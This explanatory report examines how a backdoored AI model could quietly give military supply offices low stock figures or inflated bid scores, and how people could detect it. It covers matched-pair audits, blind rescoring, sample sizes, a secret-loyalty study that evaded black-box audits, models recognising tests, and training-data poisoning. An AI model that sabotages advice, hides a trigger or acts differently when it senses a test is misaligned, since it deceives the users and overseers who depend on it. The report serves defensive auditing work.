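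σ is the standard deviation of daily demand, a measure of how much use varies from day to day, and L is the delivery time in days. If σ is 20, the mechanics use between 80 and 120 seals on about two days in three. The formula uses the square root of L because busy and quiet days partly cancel out, so total use over 16 days varies only four times as much as use on a single day. *Safety stock*, guidance from ASCM, a professional body for supply chain managers, makes the same adjustment to weekly figures, multiplying by √2 for a two-week delivery.

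The value of z depends on the service level the office chooses, which is the chance of getting through one cycle, from placing an order to receiving it, without running out. NC State University's *Safety stock* gives a z of 1.65 for a 95% service level and 1.29 for 90%. The office therefore needs about 132 spare seals for 95% and about 103 for 90%.

If the office wants a 95% chance of not running out of seals in each cycle, but the model recommends a safety stock of 103 instead of 132, the chance of running out doubles from 5% to 10%. But the officer would see a reorder point of 1,703 seals instead of 1,732, less than 2% lower.

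A shortage can also be small. In a worked example from the University of Iowa's *Reorder Point*, an office has an 18.4% chance of running out in each cycle, but its average shortage is 5 units, or 1% of 500. The lower stock of seals raises the average shortage from 1.7 to 3.8 seals per cycle. When the office runs out, it is short by about 38 seals on average, or roughly nine hours' use. The office might barely notice a nine-hour wait for most parts, but the wait would matter if a missing seal grounded a helicopter during an evacuation.

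### How long would the shortages take to show it?

Suppose the office orders seals once a month. It would run out about once every 20 months with the right safety stock and about once every ten months with the lower stock. Two or more shortages in a year would be weak evidence of a problem, since they have about a 12% chance of happening with the right stock and a 34% chance with the lower stock.

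A more careful officer might set a rule for when to raise the alarm. By common statistical standards, the rule should give a false alarm no more than 5% of the time when the stock is right, and should detect a doubled shortage rate at least 80% of the time. Meeting both standards takes about 150 cycles, in which the officer would expect seven or eight shortages with the right stock and 15 with the lower stock. At one cycle a month, that is twelve and a half years. By then, the officer would probably have changed jobs and the office would probably be using a different model.

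Pooling results across many parts shortens the time needed to notice the damage. If the model sets stock levels for 150 parts and the office orders each one monthly, the office completes 150 order cycles in a month. With 30 parts, that takes five months. Pooling helps this much only if shortages of different parts are independent, but one late lorry can cause several at once.

The office also has to know that 5% is the right rate to expect. If the mechanics actually use 102 seals a day instead of 100, or if σ is 26 instead of 20, the correct formula with the wrong figures will also produce shortages in about 10% of cycles. Pooled records can therefore show that the office holds too little stock without showing whether the model or an old estimate caused the shortfall.

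The officer can find the error without waiting by recalculating the model's figure. Entering a deviation of 20, a delivery time of 16 days and a service level of 95% into a spreadsheet gives 132, so the model's figure is 29 too low. The officer needs to check only a sample of recommendations. The first check will find the problem if every recommendation is too low, and if only 8% are, 20 random checks have about an 81% chance of including at least one.

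The figures in the spreadsheet must come directly from the office's own records. If the model had summarised those records and reported a deviation of 15.6, the formula would give 103 and seem to confirm the bad advice. The office should also choose the service level itself, because a model could openly recommend 103 by arguing that a 90% level is better value.

Asking the same model to apply the formula is a poor substitute. *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025) tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and a small Llama model on a classic exercise in ordering stock for uncertain demand. The models' ordering biases persisted even when the researchers supplied the optimal formula. Current models are much better at arithmetic, but that wouldn't help if someone had trained the model to get this answer wrong.

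### Three points on a bid

No formula can give the right answer to a purchasing decision, although offices often use one to combine bidders' scores. Suppose an office invites bids to overhaul its rotor blades and gives 60% of the marks for technical merit and 40% for price.

| Bid | Technical score | Price score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A, scored fairly | 82 | 70 | 77.2 |
| Firm B, scored fairly | 78 | 78 | 78.0 |
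| Firm A, with three extra technical points | 85 | 70 | 79.0 |

Firm B should win by 0.8 points. If the model overstates Firm A's technical score by three points, Firm A wins by one point. Two extra points would be enough to change the winner. Anyone can check the price scores against the prices, but the technical scores are a matter of judgement, and a model could easily write a convincing paragraph to support an 85.

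In blind rescoring, evaluators score the bids again without seeing the firms' names, the model's scores or its reasons. Suppose the model ranked Firm A first, but three evaluators give Firm A 76, 78 and 80 for technical merit, and Firm B 80, 82 and 84. The averages are 78 and 82, so Firm B wins, and the office learns that the model's score changed the result. It can then ask which part of Firm A's bid earned the extra points from the model.

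Real evaluators would probably disagree more than this. When two experts scored the same 50 research proposals for *IdeaScientist* (2026), the correlation between their scores was only 0.56, where 1 would be perfect agreement. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) describes a similar problem at a research facility and attributes it partly to changes in reviewers' moods and the order in which they read proposals. The paper recommends comparing every pair of proposals instead of scoring each one separately, which would take one comparison for two bids and ten for five. It also recommends using a language model to make the comparisons, but that would defeat the purpose here if the model were the one under suspicion.

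Models also make unintended scoring errors. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) found that even advanced models' scores depended on irrelevant features of the instructions, such as the order of the scoring criteria. A three-point gap on one contract is therefore poor evidence of sabotage, although it is good evidence that the contest was close.

A gap that recurs over many contracts is more informative. Suppose the differences between a model's honest scores and a blind evaluator's have a standard deviation of six points. Detecting an average overstatement of three points would take about 25 bids from the favoured firm, by the same standards as for the seals. One airfield might not receive that many in a decade, but a central purchasing agency could.

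### Do people notice bad advice?

*Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models* (Benton and colleagues, 2024) studied AI systems that deliberately mislead their users. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that language models can sabotage people's business decisions through conversation, and reports four experiments testing whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser.

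In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer. Depending on the group, the model argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it argued against the student's answer to a question the student was unsure about.

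Students who learned the correct answer after each conversation became more cautious if the model had misled them. It changed the minds of 95% of those it had always advised correctly and 61% of those it had always misled. In the second experiment, another 128 students got no such feedback, and the model changed the minds of 90% of those it had always advised correctly and 89% of those it had given four wrong answers in a row.

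A third experiment, with 420 students, used questions that the students had answered correctly with an average confidence of 95%. The model still persuaded 48% of them to abandon the right answer when it had always misled them and they had received no feedback. With feedback, that fell to 21%.

Even the students who noticed that the model was unreliable couldn't tell why. After the first experiment, those it had always misled rated honest error and deliberate deception almost equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. An officer who caught the low seal figure might correct it, assume it was an honest mistake and keep using the model for bids.

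The supply office's situation is closer to that of the students without feedback. A shortage may appear months after the advice, and a late delivery or a busy week could also explain it. When the office chooses between bids, it may never find out how the losing firm would have performed.

The students had no financial reason to be right, but paying people for correct answers may help only partly. In experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School, people solved logic puzzles with an optional chatbot that was secretly set to give some wrong answers. Dolan (2026) reports in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* that people who opened the chat followed about 80% of its wrong advice in the first study. Accuracy was about 46% without the chatbot, 71% when it was right and 31% when it was wrong. In a later study, a 20-cent bonus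 and immediate feedback raised the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%.

Bad advice can also remove the doubt that might lead someone to check it. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports that people given a chatbot became more confident even though it was wrong about half the time. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people given mostly wrong advice largely stopped choosing "I don't know". When they had no financial incentive, they answered more questions than people without AI but got fewer right.

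Professional experience helps people resist bad advice, but not enough to rely on. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The radiologists could see the mammograms for themselves, just as an officer comparing two bids could read both.

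Most of this research tested answers that were simply wrong. A safety stock of 103 is only somewhat too low, so it should be harder to notice than a wrong answer to a logic puzzle. But supply officers do this work for a living and can look up old orders, which the students couldn't.

Trust in AI advice doesn't always affect what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that people rated AI advisers as more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but that talking to either made no difference to how they donated money. This may not hold for supply advice, because people probably have firmer views about charity than about safety stock.

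### People who manage stock with a model

The experiment most relevant to the supply office is more encouraging. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) had 69 people play an ordering game based on real clothing sales, scored by profit as a share of a theoretical maximum. People who made the final decision after seeing recommendations from both a formula and a language model scored 53%. People with only the formula scored 47%, and the model working from the formula without a person scored 48%. When the model placed the orders with only occasional guidance from people, the score was 46%.

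People helped most when something visible went wrong. Some orders never arrived, but the formula still counted them as on the way, so it recommended ordering too little. The model sometimes made the same mistake, and people ordered more. They also changed the model's orders after sudden jumps in demand.

A safety stock that is 29 seals too low has no such visible effect. The model's mistakes in the game were also unintentional, so the result shows that people can correct mistakes of that kind. Good practice might even discourage the right correction. Baek and colleagues mention earlier research at four companies, where small manual changes to computer forecasts tended to make them less accurate and large changes tended to improve them. An officer who had learned to avoid small changes would leave a figure of 1,703 alone.

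### What makes a second opinion useful?

Telling people to be more sceptical could lead them to reject good advice too. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI adviser was right 75% of the time, and people overrode it in 30.5% of trials. About two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. The way the interface presented the advice affected how often people followed it, but didn't help them tell good advice from bad. With one version, they accepted 67.8% of correct advice and overrode 43.8% of wrong advice. With another, they accepted 77.4% of correct advice and overrode 35.4% of wrong advice.

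A warning can work well if it identifies the problem. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 488 people sought advice from a model with a harmful hidden aim. Some saw warnings in the interface that pointed out manipulative tactics and explained the aim behind them. Their beliefs shifted 78% less towards that aim than the beliefs of people who saw no warnings. But the interface checked for tactics such as flattery and false urgency, and a stock figure that is slightly too low contains neither.

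Recalculation is a better warning for stock levels because it gives the right number. It also provides the prompt feedback that made the students more cautious. If the office recalculated ten recommendations a week and told its officers how many were wrong, they would have reason to distrust the model long before the shortages appeared.

Where there is no formula, the second opinion has to come from a source that doesn't share the first adviser's error. The evaluator should decide before seeing the model's answer. Shaw similarly recommends that people work out their own answer and then use AI to challenge it. A second model from a different developer can help, unless it was trained on the first model's answers, as happened with the Llama version of DeepSeek-R1.

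Adding a second reviewer also helps less than one might hope. If two reviewers each independently caught 40% of bad recommendations, 36% would get past both. The share would probably be higher if the second reviewer had read the first one's approval.

Reviewers may also be least careful where their judgement matters most. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI system more when its output is harder to check, and that explanations don't reliably help and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. An office with limited time should therefore use a spreadsheet to check the stock levels and have its staff review the bids.

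### How far could the harm spread?

Slightly worse advice could do serious harm because many offices may use the same model, as they can on GenAI.mil. One office's missing seals would hardly weaken an air force. But suppose 200 offices each use the model to order 500 different parts every month. Doubling the chance of a shortage of each part from 5% to 10% would add 5,000 shortages a month.

Shortages also combine, because a repair that needs several parts can't be finished if any one of them is missing. Assuming again that shortages are independent, if a job needs ten parts and each has a 5% chance of running out during a cycle, the chance that none runs out is about 60%. At 10% each, it falls to about 35%.

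Errors also do more damage when they all run in the same direction. When offices make their own mistakes, some hold too much stock and others too little, so an office that runs out can often borrow from a neighbour. If one model's advice has lowered every office's stock, the neighbours have less to lend.

The case for limited harm starts with the errors that armed forces already make, which are far larger than an error of 29 seals. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Reliability of Army Spare Parts Forecasts* (2023) found that the Army's forecasts to the Defense Logistics Agency averaged only 20% accuracy in the 2021 financial year. The Army overstated its needs for some parts by $202 million and ordered $148 million of others that it hadn't forecast. In 2025 the Inspector General found that the Army held too many of some parts for its M88 recovery vehicle and too few of certain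 essential ones (Minadeo, 2025, *IG tells Army to keep a better eye on spare parts*).

Models that nobody has tampered with also make larger errors. Baek and colleagues varied the cost of a shortage while Gemini 3 Flash managed stock without a formula. When a lost sale cost the same as storing an unsold item, the model had stock left over in 74% of periods. When a lost sale cost 19 times as much, the model should have kept far more in reserve, but it had stock left over in only 76% of periods. An air force that needs to avoid shortages might get similar advice from such a model.

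Buffers limit the harm further. A central depot may hold spare seals, a mechanic may keep a few in a drawer, and an officer can pay for faster delivery. Some of these buffers would shrink if the same model set their levels, but the mechanic's spares wouldn't.

Sabotage this mild might also matter less in a crisis than in peacetime. Suppose fighting raises the use of seals by 10% before the office adjusts its orders. The chance of running out would be about 64% with the right safety stock and 76% with the lower one, so most of the risk would come from failing to foresee the fighting. An attacker who wanted a decisive effect would need larger errors, which people would be more likely to notice.

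Large ordinary errors make sabotage less damaging, but they also help to hide it. The Army couldn't produce the records needed to recreate its forecasts, so the Inspector General's auditors struggled to identify why the forecasts were wrong. Without such records, an office couldn't recalculate a suspicious stock level either. Keeping the figures behind each recommendation would help explain ordinary errors and check suspicious stock levels, and it costs little.

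For stock levels, the most likely damage is a slow loss of readiness, and any office that keeps good records and checks a sample of its figures could find the cause quickly. Contracts are more worrying because the office can't use a spreadsheet to show that Firm A deserved a score of 82. The office can also correct a low stock level with its next order, but it may have to work with the wrong supplier for years.

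## Why do behavioural tests tend to miss it?

A buyer who wants to find a backdoor before the model advises anyone usually relies on a behavioural test, a black-box audit that judges the model by its answers. An auditor who happened to ask about pumps, both as a civilian operator and as a military supply officer, would see the gap between 18 and 15 within a few dozen answers. But auditors usually don't know which users, questions or errors to look for, and trying many possibilities takes a great many answers.

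### Searching for a secret loyalty

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, published by Lamerton and Roger in May 2026, describes the closest experiment to this problem. They took three sizes of Qwen-2.5 (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters), an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained each to encourage extreme, harmful acts on behalf of a particular politician, but only if the user held extreme views and wanted to help that politician. With everyone else, the models were supposed to behave like ordinary assistants.

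The loyalty activated in about 70% of 200 suitable conversations at each model size. It appeared in 1.5% to 2.5% of similar conversations that lacked the activating condition, and at most once in 100 conversations where the user supported a different politician. In ordinary chat, the test models' answers were almost indistinguishable from the original Qwen models' answers.

The researchers then audited the models at five levels of prior knowledge. They began with five "static" methods, which use prompts written in advance. These included asking the model directly about its loyalty, writing the beginning of a confession for it to finish, and letting it write both sides of a conversation. Each method produced 30 answers per model at each level. The table gives the best result from any method on any of the three models.

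| What the auditor knows | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The condition that activates this loyalty, but not whom it serves | 0% |
| Whom this loyalty serves, but not what activates it | 17% |
| Both | 33% |

An auditor who suspects that a model treats military users badly, but doesn't know who would benefit, knows about as much as the auditor in the third row. The static methods found nothing there, even though that auditor knew which condition to test. One reason may be that most of these methods try to make the model reveal its loyalty rather than measure what it does. Questioning a model about its motives would be even less useful if it had only learned to set military stock levels a little low, because it may have no loyalty to describe.

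Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that converses with a model and adapts to its replies. It ran 20 conversations per model at each level. Petri scored the test models and the originals about the same until it knew both the politician and the activating condition. Once it knew both, people who read the transcripts found the behaviour in 40% to 50% of the test models' conversations. But they also found loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations with the smallest original model. The smallest test model's 40% was therefore not evidence of a loyalty, though an auditor who hadn't tested the original might have been sure that it was.

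Comparing politicians gave clearer results. Using the static methods and full knowledge, the researchers asked the 7-billion-parameter model about the right politician and four others. They detected the loyalty in 18% of answers about the right one and 4% to 8% of answers about the others.

Checking the training data worked better than questioning the finished model. The researchers mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones in three proportions and had another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each mixture were. Of the conversations it rated most concerning, five of seven were poisoned when 12.5% of the data was poisoned, three of five at 6.25%, and one of three at 3.125%. Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation.

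Those figures show how many alarms were genuine but leave out the poisoned conversations that the monitor missed. A random hundred conversations from the first mixture would contain 12 or 13 poisoned ones on average, so more than half of the poisoned ones probably didn't get the top rating. The poisoned conversations were also easy to spot because they encouraged political violence. A training example in which an assistant recommends 15 pumps and explains the savings on storage would not look suspicious.

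The audit results also have limits. Finding nothing in 30 answers is compatible with a true detection rate as high as 11%. The experiment was also easier than the real problem in one respect. Its payload was blatant, so an auditor who triggered it would almost certainly recognise it, whereas an auditor could read the supply office's bad advice and approve it.

Auditing may have been harder in another respect, because the loyalty activated much less reliably in conversations unlike those in its training. In the models trained on the three diluted mixtures, it appeared in only three of 300 Petri conversations. Some of the audits failed because the behaviour wasn't happening, but a loyalty that seldom activates in unfamiliar conversations would also be less useful to an attacker. Lamerton and Roger think that an attacker with more resources could make the behaviour more reliable, which should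 also make it easier to provoke in an audit.

### Audits that did better

Other black-box audits have had more success. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) built 56 test models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and had an AI agent investigate them. The agent could make ten guesses after each investigation, and one correct guess counted as a success. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58% with the best black-box tool, a higher rate than with any tool for inspecting a model's internal workings.

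One of the 14 behaviours, like the supply office's backdoor, depends on who is asking. The model gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and normal feedback to everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. Using a tool that makes a model write the user's messages instead of its own replies, it identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model had produced imaginary users who said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to test how the model treated people from different companies. A model with a military backdoor might likewise produce imaginary users who say they are quartermasters, revealing the context that the auditor had failed to guess.

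Lamerton and Roger found nothing with a similar method until they knew who the politician was. This may be because they tried fewer prompts. The successful tool in AuditBench used a second model to write a large and varied set of prompts, and a simpler version without the second model did no better than ordinary chat. Lamerton and Roger wrote ten prompts by hand for each method, so their results probably understate what a persistent black-box audit could find.

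How well these tools worked depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the test models. On the hardest group, the agent succeeded in 22.2% of runs on average, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The agent also misread good evidence. It had summaries that directly described one model becoming steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but it mistook this behaviour for flattery.

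Banerjee and Aarne conclude that black-box testing alone is insufficient for national security because it is unlikely to uncover some kinds of tampering. AuditBench suggests this is too pessimistic for behaviour that is easy to recognise once it appears. It offers less reassurance about errors such as advice to stock three pumps too few, because an auditor would have to recognise the error as part of a pattern.

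### Comparing matched pairs

A matched-pair test looks for such a pattern directly, without relying on the model to disclose it. Medical researchers use the same design to look for bias. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) had models rate the urgency of written emergency cases, then rate each case again with one added phrase about, for example, the patient's housing or insurance. It instructed the models to consider only clinical severity. The clinical facts stayed the same, so the added phrase was responsible for any change in the rating.

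The researchers also switched off the random variation in the models' answers, so that chance could not explain a change. An auditor with a copy of the model can do the same, and a single pair of answers may then reveal a difference on one question. Showing that the model generally treats military users worse still takes many questions.

The comparison has to separate the effect of the user's military identity from the effect of disclosing anything personal. *CompAIssionate Other* (2026), an audit of how models respond to people in distress, tested each post under 16 conditions. Most added a statement of identity, such as being Muslim or disabled, but two had the user claim to be a student or a teacher, to measure the effect of disclosure alone. A supply test could include users from a railway and a hospital for the same purpose. If the model recommends 15 pumps to the military, railway and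 hospital users alike, the military identity has little effect on that recommendation.

A bigger problem is that a military user may legitimately need different advice. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) sensibly recommends that auditors who rewrite a conversation keep everything relevant to the right answer and remove only what should not affect it. The statement "I order parts for an air force" fits both categories. It shouldn't lower the quality of the advice, but it may be a good reason to assume that a shortage would have serious consequences.

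Suppose the question doesn't say how much risk of running short is acceptable. An honest model might recommend 18 pumps to the civilian operator, with a risk of about 4%, and 21 to the air force, with a risk of about 0.6%. A matched-pair test would show a difference, although nothing is wrong. If a backdoor took three pumps off the air force's recommendation, the model would recommend 18 to both users, and the auditor would see identical answers and pass the model.

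The auditor should compare each answer with the correct one as well as with its pair. For stock levels, this means specifying the acceptable risk in the question and calculating the correct level separately.

Purchasing decisions need a different control, because no calculation gives the right answer. An auditor can compare the model's advice to the air force with its advice to a civilian buyer that also needs deliveries on time, such as an air ambulance service. If the model recommends the punctual firm to the ambulance service and the cheaper, less reliable firm to the air force, the air force's special needs can't easily explain the difference. The auditor can also swap the two firms' names while keeping their prices and delivery records the same, much as Lamerton and Roger swapped politicians. If the model still prefers the same name for military buyers, it is responding to the firm's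 name, not its price or delivery record.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes several precautions that would suit both kinds of question in a supply test. One is a null test, which compares two batches of answers given under identical conditions. If two batches of civilian answers differ from each other as much as they differ from the military answers, the apparent effect is noise. Another is a positive control, a case with a known effect that the test ought to detect. For the supply office, this could be a model that researchers had trained to give low stock figures. The auditor should also decide beforehand how small a difference would be harmless, because failing to find a difference does not show that there isn't one.

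### How many answers are enough?

The number of answers an auditor needs depends mostly on how large the difference is. For a test that scores each answer as right or wrong, a standard approximation is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of answers in each condition, and p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. As for the seals, the values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% limit on false alarms (here counting differences in either direction) and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% power. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a version for language models that accounts for pairing and for repeated answers to the same question.

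CrowdStrike reported error rates of 19% for DeepSeek-R1's code with plain instructions and 27.2% with the most striking added context. For these rates, the bracket is 0.352 and the squared difference is 0.0067, so the auditor needs about 410 answers in each condition. If the higher rate were 21%, the auditor would need about 6,300 in each, because the difference would be about a quarter as large and the formula squares it.

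These figures assume that the answers are independent. Pairing the questions can reduce the number needed, because a hard question tends to be hard in both versions and its difficulty largely cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that a model's variation from one answer to the next usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. An auditor with only a few dozen good supply problems can therefore learn a lot by asking each many times and averaging the results, though every repeat adds work.

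Scoring the size of an error rather than just its presence helps much more. Suppose a model's honest answers to the pump question have a standard deviation of two pumps, and the backdoor lowers the answer by three pumps in 70% of military conversations. About 20 answers in each condition would be enough to detect the difference. The pump question is easy to audit for someone who already suspects it.

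Most of the testing is needed because the auditor doesn't know which users or questions to suspect. An auditor might choose ten military roles, four ways of conveying each role and five kinds of supply question, which makes 200 combinations. Testing each at the usual 5% threshold would produce about ten false alarms even if the model were sound. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to 0.025%. The auditor then needs about 1,060 answers per condition instead of 410 to detect the rise from 19% to 27.2%. With a matched civilian version of every combination, the total is about 425,000 answers. Detecting a rise from 19% to 21% would take about 6.5 million.

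Differences between models can look statistically significant when testers don't correct for the number of comparisons. *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing test results, reanalysed a public ranking of language models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were no longer significant after this correction.

Pooling all the military answers would avoid the correction and work well against a backdoor that responds to any military context, but not against a narrow one. If only one of the 200 combinations activated the backdoor, an 8.2-point rise in errors would shrink to 0.04 points in the pooled result. It would be better to test every combination on a few questions, then retest the most suspicious ones on new questions.

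Looking for a beneficiary multiplies the work again. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing each plausible beneficiary with each plausible activating condition, but they expect an exhaustive search to be impractical for even a moderately broad set of combinations. With 40 supplier firms, 50 military contexts and 20 conversations for each pairing, an auditor would need 40,000 conversations.

A computer can generate that many conversations, but a person or an AI also has to judge them. In Lamerton and Roger's static tests, an AI judge flagged 106 answers as showing the loyalty, and a human check confirmed only 71 of them. Slightly bad purchasing advice would be harder to judge than incitement to violence.

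### When the backdoor misfires

An auditor may not need to guess the trigger if the backdoor also activates for civilians. Military users are a small minority of the public, so even a low rate of false activation could give civilians more bad answers in total than the intended targets get.

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is military and the backdoor activates in 70% of those. In a million conversations, it would then activate in 700 of the 1,000 military ones. The table shows the results for different rates of false activation among the other 999,000.

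| Rate of false activation | Civilian conversations affected | Share of activations on target |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% of all civilian conversations | About 15,000 | About 4% |
| 1.5% of near misses and 0.01% of the rest, if 2% are near misses | About 400 | About 64% |
| 0.01% of all civilian conversations | About 100 | About 88% |

The 1.5% rate is misapplied in the first row, which makes the attack look far more indiscriminate than it probably would be. The rate comes from Lamerton and Roger's 7-billion-parameter model, which misfired in three of 200 near misses, conversations designed to resemble the real condition. People asking for recipes or help with homework would presumably set off a military backdoor much less often than wargamers and aid workers would. The middle row is probably more realistic, although its 2% is only a guess.

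The attacker can't easily be sure how often the backdoor activates by mistake either. To be 95% confident that this happens in fewer than 0.01% of ordinary conversations, they would have to run about 30,000 of them without a single false activation. An attacker who had tested only a few hundred could release a backdoor that misfired far more often than expected.

False activations would give an auditor examples to repeat and vary, and their pattern could reveal what the backdoor is for. Lamerton and Roger also trained a less selective model, which activated in 19% of conversations about the wrong politician. Most of these errors involved politicians who resembled the right one, so an auditor who collected them could have worked out roughly whom the model served. Similarly, if the people receiving low stock figures were wargamers, aid workers and helicopter mechanics, an auditor would have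 good reason to test military users next.

This works only if someone notices that the answers are bad. A wargamer has no reason to complain about having too few pumps, because the pumps are imaginary. The aid worker might eventually run short, but would probably blame a late delivery. The company running the model is better placed to notice, because it can search its records for stock recommendations, recalculate them and see who received the low ones.

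Banerjee and Aarne note that developers can more easily detect a trigger in their own tests if it activates too often, so attackers have a reason to make it narrower. But a narrower trigger may also miss more of the target's conversations.

People sometimes learn about selective treatment from the developer rather than from its effects. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model silently passed some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model. Fortune (2026) reported that this information came from the system card, the long safety document published with the model. Anthropic told Fortune that it apologised and had decided to make the safeguard visible. The model was only days old, so users had had little time to find the practice by testing, but the developer had already described it. Nobody would have such a description of a backdoor.

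If the military uses exactly the same model as a public product, civilian users may expose the backdoor when it activates for them by mistake. This can't happen if a contractor has fine-tuned a separate copy that only the armed forces use. Every user of that copy is an intended target, so even a crude trigger causes no false activations.

The buyer can recover part of the missing signal by asking the military copy many civilian questions and comparing its answers with the public version's. This might reveal false activations, or it could show that the copy is worse for everyone, because an attacker who knows that only military staff will use a model doesn't need a trigger. If there is no trigger, an ordinary set of supply questions with known answers would expose the problem.

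### Models that recognise tests

All these tests rely on the model treating an auditor's imaginary supply office as it would a real one. This is becoming less safe to assume, because models are getting better at telling tests from ordinary use.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models records of 413 test conversations and 333 real ones and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more like a test than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a similar distinction in the internal activations of all six models it studied.

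These results show that models can recognise tests when asked to, but not that they do so unprompted or behave differently as a result. Researchers often look for signs of recognition in the reasoning a model writes before its answer, but models don't always mention it there. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. When the institute asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of tests, down from 11% for Opus 4.5. An auditor who relied on what the models wrote would have concluded that recognition was becoming rarer.

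How often models mention being tested doesn't follow a consistent trend. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned it significantly more often than earlier models did.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Donnelly and colleagues describe studies in which strengthening or weakening a model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour on safety tests. In other work, adding statements about being tested to the reasoning of open-weight models, or removing them, had at most a small effect on the models' answers. Most of this research concerns whether models behave safely, so it is weak evidence of how they would calculate a stock level.

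Whether a model recognises a test seems to depend heavily on the test's format. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it believed it was being tested. With instructions that reminded it of its identity, the model added the symbol on more than 99% of questions from two well-known question sets, but on almost none of the tasks where it acted as an agent. It also added the symbol in about 15% of real conversations with the public. This is one specially trained model, but the results suggest that a model would recognise an audit more easily if it consisted of exam questions about military supply than if it resembled realistic office work.

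The simplest kind of military backdoor doesn't depend on recognising tests. A model that has learned to associate military supply questions with low stock figures should give low figures to an imaginary air force as well as a real one, so it would fail a good matched-pair test. The danger is greater if the model also considers whether the situation is real. The loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's study was meant to activate only when the user seemed sincere, which may be one reason Petri's invented users so rarely triggered it.

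An auditor can make tests harder to distinguish from real use by basing them on real work. The supply office could resend last year's questions through its normal accounts, changing only who appears to be asking. A capable model might still detect something odd about an old order or a repeated request. Checking a random sample of the answers the office is about to use avoids this problem, because the questions behind them come from its ordinary work.

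## What can inspection of the training data and the model reveal?

Inspecting the training data or the model can expose a backdoor even if nobody recognises 15 pumps as a bad answer. But few buyers have the access they need. An office that uses GenAI.mil sees only the answers. A contractor who adapts an open-weight model has its weights and the fine-tuning examples, but rarely the original training data. Usually only the developer has both the weights and all the training data.

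The best results so far come from small models with a fixed phrase as the trigger and an obvious payload. One recent method also works on triggers based on meaning, including one that depends on the user's employer. Nobody has tested any of these methods on subtly worse logistics or procurement advice.

### Records and screening of training data

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers record where and when they collected each piece of training data, which model wrote it if a model did, and every later change to it. They also recommend regularly checking the hashes of stored data. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

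These records help an auditor who already suspects something, though they don't show which examples are poisoned. If a model advises air forces to stock too few pumps, the records might show that most of its training examples about military stock came from one subcontractor. Banerjee and Aarne think the examples behind a known behaviour should be easier to find than poison in general, but they list both tasks as open problems.

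Screening is an attempt to remove poisoned examples before training. A filter, which may itself be a language model, checks each example and rejects suspicious ones. The developer can test the filter by planting known bad examples and counting how many it catches.

A determined attacker could still get enough poisoned documents past a very good filter. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, about 250 were enough to create a simple backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that if a filter caught 99.9% of such documents, the attacker would need to plant about 250,000 for 250 to get through. That is a thousand times as much work, but the planted documents would still make up only 0.00029% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process). Attackers can also write poisoned examples that look innocent to current filters, and strict filters discard a lot of good text.

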